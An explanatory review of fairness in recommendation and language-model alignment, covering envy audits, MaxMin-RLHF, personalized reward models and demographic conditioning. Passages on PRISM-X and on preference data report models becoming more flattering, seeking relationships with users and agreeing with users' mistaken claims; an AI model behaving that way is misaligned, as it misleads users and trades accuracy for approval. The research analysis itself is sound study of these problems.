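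The margin-of-error formula gives a rough estimate of how long such an audit takes. Suppose a user's own recommendations are 20 percentage points better than each of the 75 alternatives, and the auditor shows every policy equally often. Ruling out all the alternatives then takes about 240,000 recommendations to this one user.

An earlier version of the paper reduced the testing burden by checking whether demographic groups, rather than individuals, would on average prefer another group's recommendations. Tests on the original MovieLens groups defined by gender and occupation took between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, with one recommendation per user in each round. Do and colleagues then duplicated users at random to simulate a larger service, and found that 150 rounds were enough for groups of about 150 people defined by age and gender. But a group's average can hide envy in smaller groups within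 it. Groups based on gender, age or occupation alone showed no envy, whereas nine of the roughly 120 groups that combined age and occupation did.

### When nobody has the right list

The audit can find someone whose preferences differ from the group's only if the service already gives another user what that person wants. It would miss the two people who wanted Y when all ten received X, because nobody received Y. Do and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulated recommender. When they restricted its model to a single factor, it gave everyone the same popular items and caused no envy. Envy appeared when the model became flexible enough to serve some tastes but not others, and declined once it could represent most of them.

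In *Envy-Free but Still Unfair*, Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) mainly object that a user can be served badly without envying anyone. In their example, 99 users like only blue items and one likes only red items. If everyone gets the same five blue items, the red user has a utility of 0 but envies nobody. They conclude that envy is generally not an appropriate measure of fairness in recommendation.

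Aird and colleagues are right about "no envy" verdicts. Do and colleagues had also warned that a system which follows only one group's tastes can pass, and they recommended using several fairness measures together. But "envy" verdicts are still useful, as another of Aird and colleagues' examples shows. Each blue user gets two blue items and three red ones, while the red user gets two red and three blue. Everyone has a utility of 2 but would get 3 from a list of the other type. Aird and colleagues call this outcome fair despite the envy. It is hard to see why users should accept it when the service could make all of them better off with lists it already produces.

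An auditor could expand the alternatives to include lists that nobody currently receives, such as one made up entirely of red items. This would help with tastes the auditor can anticipate, but it cannot cover every possibility. With 2,500 songs and ten situations in which to recommend one, there are about 10³⁴ policies that might be best for somebody.

### Whether a click shows what someone prefers

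In AIhub's *Interview with Virginie Do* (2022), Do describes estimating preferences from noisy feedback such as likes, shares or ratings. The confidence intervals allow for random noise, but more data does not correct the error if people systematically click on things they do not value.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of records from ordinary use of a mobile news app. The topics that 698 users had said they preferred only partly matched the topics they clicked on, though more often than chance would predict. The mismatch does not show whether stated preferences or clicks are closer to what people want. A click in these records shows that someone opened an article, not that they read it.

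Explicit ratings can mislead too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people to compare four language models blind. One was trained on the participant's own earlier ratings and another on everyone's ratings together. People liked these two about equally, and both more than a generic model. But the training also made the models more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People favored this behavior in short conversations, even though it may harm them in the long run. An envy audit that used such ratings could report that a user would be better off with a more flattering model.

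Another option is to show people two complete lists and ask which they prefer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one based on an interview about their preferences. They chose the interview-based feed 40 per cent of the time and the baseline 38 per cent. Only this direct comparison revealed that asking people what they want did not guarantee a feed they would prefer. However, few people would compare their own list with those of 75 strangers.

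### Experimenting on users, or on their records

An envy audit gives people recommendations meant for somebody else. Do and colleagues say the auditor must follow the ethical standards for randomized experiments and check that the swaps do not endanger privacy. If a user's recommendations reflect an illness, for example, showing them to a stranger could reveal it. The limit on losses does not prevent this, because it protects only the average reward of the person being tested. It would also allow a few alcohol adverts to reach someone who has stopped drinking, as long as the other recommendations were good enough.

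Researchers can avoid these risks by using old records, as Rampisela and colleagues did in their 2026 comparison of fairness measures. They simulated giving each user's list of ten items to every other user and counted how many items matched the recipient's held-back record. They classed a user as envious if someone else's list raised the share of matches by more than 0.05. On a dataset of shared videos, between 39 and 91 per cent of users were envious, depending on the recommender. The calculation took about 4 to 34 minutes per recommender, depending on the dataset, compared with months for a live test.

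These high figures probably overstate real envy. In a list of ten items, one extra match raises the share by 0.1, which is enough to count a user as envious. Each user's list in the video data was also compared with thousands of others, one of which could easily contain an extra match by luck. The live audit guards against this by repeating each comparison until chance is an unlikely explanation. It can also reveal that a user likes something they have never tried, which old records cannot show.

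## Training a language model for its worst-served group

A recommender can give every user a different list, but a language model usually has the same training in every conversation. If that training makes its answers long, people who prefer short answers get long ones too, unless they ask for shorter ones.

### How one reward model averages people

Developers commonly shape a model's answers by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). After training the model on good examples, they ask people called annotators to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to those choices. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that someone prefers the first answer:

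P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

Finally, they adjust the language model to maximize

average score − β × (distance from the model before this step)

A small β lets the model change a lot in pursuit of a higher score.

Suppose 20 people use a model that can answer in style X or style Y. In group 1, seven users want X and three want Y. In group 2, six want X and four want Y. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons and always picks the style they want, X wins 65 per cent of the time. The reward model's best-fitting scores for X and Y then differ by ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The reward model does not record that seven of the 20 users consistently want Y.

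The last step of training magnifies the majority's lead. If the model used both styles equally often before this step, the optimal odds of X to Y after it are e^(0.62/β). With β = 0.1, the model answers in style X 99.8 per cent of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example of an even split, in which one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one. The reward model scores the two answers about equally, which helps neither user.

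More data does not solve this. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a group's loss from a single reward model is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the annotators and ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups. They also tested a single reward model on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices correctly. That fell to 49 per cent when the first group was twice as large, and to 42 per cent, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the larger group stayed at about 72 per cent.

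### Helping the lowest-scoring cluster

The method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, MaxMin-RLHF, replaces the single reward model with several:

1. Start with one reward model for each expected cluster of annotators.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own annotators, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters settle.
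4. Find the cluster whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score, and adjust the language model to raise that score.
5. Repeat step 4, because another cluster may now have the lowest score.

For step 2, suppose an annotator made three choices. One reward model assigns those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another assigns them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The products are 0.504 and 0.024, so the annotator joins the first model's cluster.

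Step 4 works only if scores from different reward models are comparable, but the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores within each model. Adding 5 to every score in one cluster's model would fit the comparisons just as well, yet it could stop that cluster from ever counting as the worst off. A developer therefore has to put the scores on a common scale first.

The original tests used models that are now old and small. In one test, 80 per cent of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward model, and reviews that were both positive and short when trained with MaxMin-RLHF.

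Three further tests used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original's on 50 prompts. MaxMin-RLHF won 56 to 60 per cent of the time when judged by the second group's preferences. A single reward model won only 45 to 46 per cent when the first group supplied ten times as many annotators. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on the same mix. That model won 52 to 54 per cent, which is 2 to 8 percentage points less than MaxMin-RLHF. The first group also did one or two points better with MaxMin-RLHF, so the tests show no harm to that group.

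### Groups that the developer names in advance

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, pursue a similar aim without a separate reward model. They train the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each comparison more likely and the rejected one less likely. The goal is to minimize the average error, or loss, of whichever group has the highest. Each group has a weight, which the method updates after each comparison from that group:

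new weight = old weight × e^(step size × loss × N/N_g)

Here N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from group g. The method rescales the weights to add up to 1, then uses them to set how strongly each comparison changes the model. Groups that the model has served badly therefore get more influence.

Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method requires each annotator's group label. It also adds the group to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers.

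In simulations with 300 comparisons, the method reduced the worst-served group's error more than giving small groups extra weight did. The difference was clearest when the groups wanted different things, since extra weight for small groups does nothing when all groups are the same size.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, another small model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using 309 to 712 questions per country. Their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served countries. But for each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as its preference. If 51 per cent of Egyptians chose an answer, the researchers recorded it as Egypt's preference and ignored the other 49 per cent.

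Using individual answers would have caused another problem, because a group label cannot perfectly predict the answers of members who disagree. For the 20 users, the lowest possible loss is 0.61 in group 1 and 0.67 in group 2, whose members disagree more. The method would therefore keep shifting weight to group 2 even after the model had learned everything it could about both groups.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-served group may be too cautious and lower average performance. They offer a setting that balances worst-group and average performance but leave open how to choose it. When groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, their method has no significant advantage over ordinary training.

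### When the minority is very small

MaxMin-RLHF works least well for the smallest minorities, which need it most. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) ran a similar film-review test with smaller minorities in *SharedRep-RLHF* and found that the minority's score fell as its share of annotators shrank. Its score came close to the majority's only once it made up about 20 per cent of annotators.

The minority's reward model learns only from the minority's comparisons, and its likely error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1 per cent minority supplies 100, so the error of its reward model may be about ten times as large as that of a model trained on all 10,000. The max-min step then trains the language model to raise a score that may not reflect what the minority wants.

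Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a small set of traits from everyone's comparisons and separately learns how much each group cares about each trait. They tested it on film reviews and school maths problems. For films, both groups wanted short reviews, but the minority also wanted them to be positive. For maths, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

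| Minority's share | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods fell well short of max-min training with the groups' true preferences, which scored 0.808 for films and 0.415 for maths. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was tiny. In the maths test, a minority of 15 per cent or more did better with its own reward model, probably because it then had enough data and the shared traits only hindered it. Both tests gave the groups something in common by design, and a minority whose preferences overlap little with anyone else's would gain less from sharing traits.

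Averaging can fail groups of equal size too. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 wanted concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model predicted 46.9 per cent of their choices correctly. Separate reward models for three learned clusters raised this to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The paper calls the best-served group the majority, although the groups were the same size. Its results therefore show the harm from conflicting preferences, not from being outnumbered. The paper did not use the reward models to train a language model.

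### One style, a mixture or a style for each person

Better reward models do not remove the conflict between the 20 users. Each user again gets a utility of 1 from an answer in their preferred style and 0 from an answer in the other style.

| Rule | Group 1 average | Group 2 average | Worst-off person | People with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 |
| X and Y equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
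| Each person's own style | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Always answering in style X gives seven people no utility. Mixing the styles equally helps those seven, but it lowers both group averages and cuts total utility from 13 to 10. Adapting the style to each user gives everyone a utility of 1.

If the model cannot adapt, a max-min objective may favour either of the first two rules, depending on whether it compares the utility of groups or individuals. Most people in both demographic groups want X, so always using X is best for the worse-off group, just as it is under ordinary averaging. The best rule for the worst-off individual is to mix the styles equally.

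Clusters learned from preferences can protect people whose poor results are hidden in a demographic group's average. Here, MaxMin-RLHF would put the 13 people who want X in one cluster and the seven who want Y in another, whatever their demographic group. Everyone in a cluster wants the same style, so the cluster's average shows how well each member is served. To help the worse-off cluster, MaxMin-RLHF would mix the two styles equally.

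This works only if there are enough clusters, and the developer usually sets their number in advance. Suppose one of the 13 people wants a third style, Z. With two clusters, that person is grouped with people who want something else and gets nothing. With three, the max-min rule uses each style a third of the time, because it gives a cluster of one as much weight as a cluster of 12. Everyone's utility is then one third, down from one half for the other 19 people.

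The trade-off is milder when one answer can satisfy several wishes, as the short, positive film reviews did.

### Disagreement within countries

Grouping people by demographics hides more when members of the same group disagree more. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposing values, such as tradition and secular reasoning; one was balanced; and one was the language model Llama 3.3's standard answer.

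People's choices ranged widely between the opposing values within each of the five countries, but the overall patterns were similar across countries. A model adapted to the average French or Indian user would therefore have missed most of the variation on these prompts. Questions that are more political might divide the countries further.

Part of the spread between individuals must be luck. If the two main value dimensions were equally common, each person saw about seven prompts on each. The main analysis left out choices of the standard answer, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time. That leaves about three choices per dimension for a typical American, so even people who chose at random would have had widely differing scores. The survey shows that people in the same country choose different answers, but not how consistent each person's preferences are.

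According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), people disagree about as much over whether a chatbot's answer is safe as over whether a comment is toxic. Demographic attributes, especially age, help to predict the toxicity ratings but are of little use for predicting the safety ratings.

Developers need demographic labels to check whether a model serves some groups worse than others, even where preferences cut across demographic groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that reverses these rates matches the overall figure of 50 per cent but misrepresents both groups.

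Neither kind of group can reveal a preference that the comparisons never tested. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that, when a model wrote four answers to the same prompt in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer with traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. They used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In separate tests, models trained on ordinary sets of answers barely learned to express a chosen value. Models trained on the more diverse sets expressed it better than the original model about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

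### A reward model for each person

Giving all 20 users their own style requires learning what each one wants, and most people provide very little data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a public website for comparing chatbots that had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons.

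Personalized reward models therefore share most of what they learn. A typical one calculates several component scores for each answer, the same for everyone, and gives each user u a personal set of weights:

score for user u = Σ_k (weight of u on component k) × (score of the answer on component k)

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split these weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part, then measured what the personal part added. Their data came from 200 Community Alignment annotators with a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing reward model predicted 64 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Learning the common weights raised this to 67 per cent, but adding the personal weights made no measurable difference, even for the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons.

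For new users who had given up to 50 comparisons, adding personal weights to the common ones never improved predictions. With only five comparisons, it made them 1.2 points worse. This fits the PRISM-X experiment, in which people liked a model trained on their own ratings about as much as one trained on everyone's.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong and simple. For invented users with opposing tastes, personal weights predicted 91 per cent of choices, compared with 52 per cent for a common set. The real annotators may differ too little or too inconsistently for the method to detect, or in ways that such weights cannot express. Published accuracy figures for LoRe, an earlier method of this type, were higher, but its developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a software bug had affected those figures.

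An average gain of zero could still hide a few unusual people who benefit. If one user in 200 gained 30 percentage points, the average would rise by only 0.15 points, too little to detect in this experiment. LoRe with one component also cannot represent someone who dislikes what others like, because it does not allow negative weights. This version predicted 51 per cent of the invented users' choices, while the method that allows negative weights predicted 89 per cent. Adding a second component to LoRe closed the gap.

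Larger reward models are not reliably better at this task. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of user-specific preferences, a model with 7 billion parameters scored between 66 and 75 per cent across three subject areas, while a model from the same family with 20 billion parameters scored between 63 and 67 per cent.

### When people prefer to hear that they are right

A reward model that learns one person's preferences can also learn that person's mistakes. Someone who rewards agreement with a false belief has little influence when a developer pools the choices of 20 people, but no one else's choices offset theirs in a reward model trained on them alone.

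*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons for this danger. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in their own conversations, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 20 per cent. In Community Alignment, the figures were 16 and 14 per cent. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless, because people also favoured agreement when the user was right.

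The two datasets differed most when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In those cases, the more agreeable answer led by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because a personalized reward model would probably learn from the same kind of data, users' reactions in their own conversations.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 language models and found that placing a profile of the user before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The evidence is indirect, because they gave the models information about users and did not train personalized reward models. Conversations with a different person also increased inappropriate agreement, so a close match to the user was not the only cause.

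A developer could reduce the risk by personalizing only style, such as length or formality, and keeping the same standard of accuracy for everyone. This would be enough for the 20 users, who differ only in the style they want. This approach is harder to apply to moral advice, where a good answer may depend on the user's values.

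## Telling a language model a user's demographic profile

Few people give a service enough data to train a personalized reward model, but many will state their age or occupation. *Demographic conditioning* means giving a language model such attributes so that it adapts its answers. However, people with the same attributes can differ greatly, and a model given only those attributes has no basis for distinguishing them. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two white women aged 67 with identical profiles, one of whom eats 800 kilocalories a day and the other 2,200.

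### Seven models and 1,000 survey respondents

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested how demographic profiles affect language models' answers for individuals. They used 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, and 55 of its questions. Seven language models answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the respondent. In the second, it received a profile giving their age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation about careers or investments that revealed these attributes along the way.

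Accuracy is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over all respondents. It is 1 when the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly. The *homogenization rate* is the share of respondents for whom

distance(model's answers, group centre) < distance(person's own answers, group centre)

The group centre is the median answer to each question among people who share one attribute, such as level of education. Zhong and colleagues averaged the rate over the six attributes. For a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of a random member of the same group, which gave a rate of about 50 per cent.

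A person can count as homogenized even when the model's accuracy for them is perfect. Suppose a person answers three questions with 1, 5 and 9, the group centre is 5, 5 and 5, and the model answers 4, 5 and 6. Accuracy is 1, because correlation doesn't depend on how widely the answers are spread. But the model's answers are 1.4 from the centre and the person's are 5.7, so this person counts as homogenized.

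| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, conversation | Homogenized, profile | Homogenized, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
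| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

The conversation figures are averages over the two topics. A profile made five of the seven models more accurate. GPT-5.1 improved from 0.584 to 0.613, but its answers placed 80.8 per cent of people nearer the group centre than they were. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by replacing individuals with a group prototype, and call this "alignment by stereotyping".

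The gain is small for GPT-5.1, which scored 0.584 by giving everybody the same answers. Some of the gain may also come from the wording of the instructions. The models had to answer from their "general perspective" when they had no profile, but tailor the answer to the user when they had one.

### How much pull to expect

A demographic profile contains no evidence about how a person differs from others with the same attributes, so the best guess for someone known only by their group is near the group's centre. Suppose five members of a group answer a question with 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Guessing 5 for all of them gives an average squared error of 4, the lowest possible for a single guess, but it places four of the five closer to the centre than they are. With 55 questions, hardly anyone is exactly at the centre on every question, so the same strategy would homogenize almost everyone.

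The human baseline is a poor target for such a predictor. Copying the answer of another group member chosen at random gives an average squared error of 10, which is two and a half times the predictor's error. In a large group, it is twice the predictor's error. A model could therefore reach the "natural" rate of 50 per cent by predicting each person's answer much less accurately.

Some pull remains even when a model knows something about the individual. If its information explains a share R² of the variance in people's answers, then

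spread of the best predictions = R × spread of people's answers

The best predictions with an R² of 0.25 are half as spread out as the real answers. Within groups, GPT-5.1's answers were 0.55 times as spread out as people's. That spread is about right for a predictor that explains 30 per cent of the variance, but a much worse predictor could have the same spread.

Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and found that, for five models, the real labels produced more homogenization than chance on all six attributes. This shows that the models used the profiles, but not that they ignored other information about the person, because they were given only the profile.

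With a profile, Qwen2.5-7B homogenized 69.4 per cent of people and became less accurate, so the pull toward the group centre did not help it predict them. In another test, GPT-5.1 received statements about each person's values, drawn from their survey answers, along with the profile. Its homogenization rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 per cent, although a good predictor should move away from the group centre as it learns more about someone. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the statements mainly confirmed the person's group. They tested only one model this way and did not report whether its answers became more accurate.

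### Conversations invented from the same profiles

Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the homogenization rate for all seven models. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation preserves individuality better than a list of attributes.

But GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell, to 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after those about investments, both below the 0.584 it scored with no information. Four of the seven models did worse on average with a conversation than with no information. Distance from the centre does not imply closeness to the person. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest homogenization rate with a profile and also the lowest accuracy.

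The way the researchers produced the conversations helps explain this. Another model, GPT-5, played the user. It had the same demographic profile but not the real person's survey answers, so it invented any personal details it added. When GPT-5.1 moved away from the group centre, it therefore had no information about which direction led towards the real respondent.

The effect also depended on the length of the career conversation. GPT-5.1 homogenized 80 to 85 per cent of people after one or three turns, but only 24 per cent after five. Qwen2.5-72B stayed above 70 per cent throughout.

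Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison on 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the four models again gave answers that moved further from the group centre than they did with a profile. The test measured only that distance, so it cannot show whether the answers came closer to what those 80 people thought.

### When the profile misrepresents the group

A profile might still be useful if it moved a model towards the group's real views. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 models and 43,402 human ratings. People had rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale. The models rated the same texts with and without a profile.

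The researchers compared all the ratings a group gave a text, not just their average, with the probabilities the model assigned to the five points. The score is

s = 1 − (average number of steps by which the model's ratings must move to match the group's) / 4

If a model puts all its probability on a rating of 1 for a comment, while half the group rates it 1 and half rates it 3, the model's ratings must move one step on average to match the group's. This gives a score of 0.75.

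Without a profile, the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than others. Adding a profile improved the match for ten of the 11 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. For the 12 instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what the public uses, the average effect was near zero because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. Profiles moved these models closer to White raters and men, and further from women, Black raters and Asian raters.

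The loss was largest for ratings of offensiveness. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30 per cent of its ratings one step further from the raters' own. For Black women, the loss was 0.087.

To see why, Occhipinti and colleagues measured how far each group's average rating was from the overall average and compared that with how much the profile changed the models' ratings. The figures use a scale from 0 to 1.

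| Group and task | Real difference | Effect of the profile on instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, but the models exaggerated the difference by half. Women hardly differed from the average, yet the models treated them as more easily offended. The Asian profile moved the models' politeness ratings in the wrong direction.

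Adding profiles improved the models' match with Asian raters. Without profiles, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did, at 0.38 on average against 0.58, so almost any increase in their ratings helped. A better match therefore does not prove that a model has captured how a group judges politeness. Group size also did not consistently predict which groups profiles helped with, since the match improved for people with only a high school education and worsened for people with graduate degrees.

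The human figures are also noisy. Each text had about six ratings in total, so a small group's view of it could come from one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their comparisons using groups matched for the number of raters and using a simpler measure of accuracy.

How a user's attribute is conveyed can also affect a model's answers. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared names, explicit statements and past conversations as ways of conveying age, gender or race to seven models. Explicit statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did. Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to one health question when given no information about the user, but "no" when the user stated a gender, whichever it was. Given only a name, it answered "yes" for a man's name and "no" for a woman's. An audit that tested only one kind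 of cue could reach the wrong conclusion about how a model treats people.

### A person's own ratings

Training can teach a model much more about individuals than a prompt listing their attributes can. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict how particular people rate texts. Their data covered 2,614 people and included the ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues later used. One version of the model received only the text. Another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an identification number for the rater instead of these attributes, which let it learn from that person's other ratings.

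For people who appeared in the training data, giving the model their demographic attributes improved its predictions a little, and giving it their identification number improved them much more. Giving it both worked no better than giving it the number alone. For people who were not in the training data, attributes barely helped.

If the model had learned how age or education affects ratings, that knowledge should have carried over to new people. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore separated raters with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one, and found that most of the improvement came from the unique raters. In the data on intimacy, 16 people were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Black man aged 30 to 34 with a graduate degree. His attributes identified him, so the model could learn his habits without learning anything about Black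 men.

An identification number is useless for a new user, but the user's past ratings can go straight into the prompt. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested this on people whose ratings were not in the training data. They measured what each kind of evidence adds as

information = prediction loss without the evidence − prediction loss with it

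where the loss is smaller when the model gives a higher probability to the person's actual rating. Past ratings carried the most information. Next came *value profiles*, short descriptions that another language model wrote from those ratings, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". These kept over 70 per cent of the information. Demographic attributes usually added little, except on a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology predicted answers well.

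Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by value profile. For ratings of toxic chatbot conversations, two groups captured 60 per cent of the information in people's past ratings. When they used four groups, each had a similar demographic mix. A developer who divided these raters by age or race would have missed the main source of disagreement, which was how sensitive people were to toxic language. Describing values can help even when the aim is to represent a demographic group. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), descriptions of a group's values usually predicted its most common answer better than the group's name did.

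### More answers do not guarantee a better prediction

Stated values are another source of evidence. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned World Values Survey answers into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They gave GPT-4o some of a person's statements and asked it to predict others from the same person.

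| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic attributes | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

Fifty of these statements helped GPT-4o hardly more than 31 statements of demographic facts did. Even with 200, it did worse than a rule that gave everyone the most common answer worldwide. The last row shows that the statements contained useful information about individuals. A simple method that found the people who agreed most with the respondent and used their majority answer was right 73.7 per cent of the time. A small language model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task did about as well. GPT-4o is an old model, and it failed because of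 how it used the evidence.

Predictions can also score high on accuracy without telling people apart. Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7 with 3, 4, 6 and 7. Predicting 5 for all of them is wrong by 1.5 points on average. If accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range of 6, this prediction scores 0.75.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used this measure to test "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person. Each twin received its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions and then took part in 19 new studies that the person also completed. Accuracy was 0.748 with all the answers, 0.746 with only 14 demographic attributes and 0.734 with no information about the person. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated a correlation showing how well the twins reproduced the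 differences between people, which averaged 0.197 with all the answers, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no information. The extra answers helped slightly to distinguish individuals, but the usual accuracy measure hardly changed.

Results were better when the new questions resembled the old ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The correlation reached 0.590. Predictions improved as the twins received more past answers, and the answers themselves worked better than a written summary. Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict reactions to unfamiliar material, which is harder and closer to what a chatbot does when a user brings a new problem.

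Real conversations can reveal more than the invented ones did. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe an earlier experiment in which about 1,000 Americans each gave a two-hour interview. A model given a person's transcript predicted that person's survey answers 83 per cent as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. With only demographic information, the figure was 74 per cent. But a two-hour interview about someone's life contains far more information about them than a few requests for career advice.

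### What each kind of evidence gives away

Giving a model only a few attributes can still be intrusive. They may include race or immigration status, and Orlikowski and colleagues show that a rare combination can single out one person. This risk falls mainly on people who are unusual in their group, who also have the least to gain from a prediction based on averages.

Past judgments predict people better than demographic profiles do, but they disclose many separate opinions. The raters in *Beyond Demographics* each supplied about 40 to 350 ratings, and the people the twins were modeled on spent almost two and a half hours answering questions. Disclosing such opinions may be harmless when they are about films, but not when they are about political or sexual content.

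A value profile is shorter, and the user can read and correct it. But it may state a belief the person never expressed, because different values can explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles. A profile that leaves out demographics can still reveal them. The profiles for the political survey came only from people's answers, yet when the researchers grouped people by profile, one group was almost entirely conservative and another was mostly liberal.

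Storing summaries reduces the amount of data kept, but the loss of accuracy varies. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarizing interviews barely affected predictions in one study, while a summary of survey answers did worse than the full record in another.

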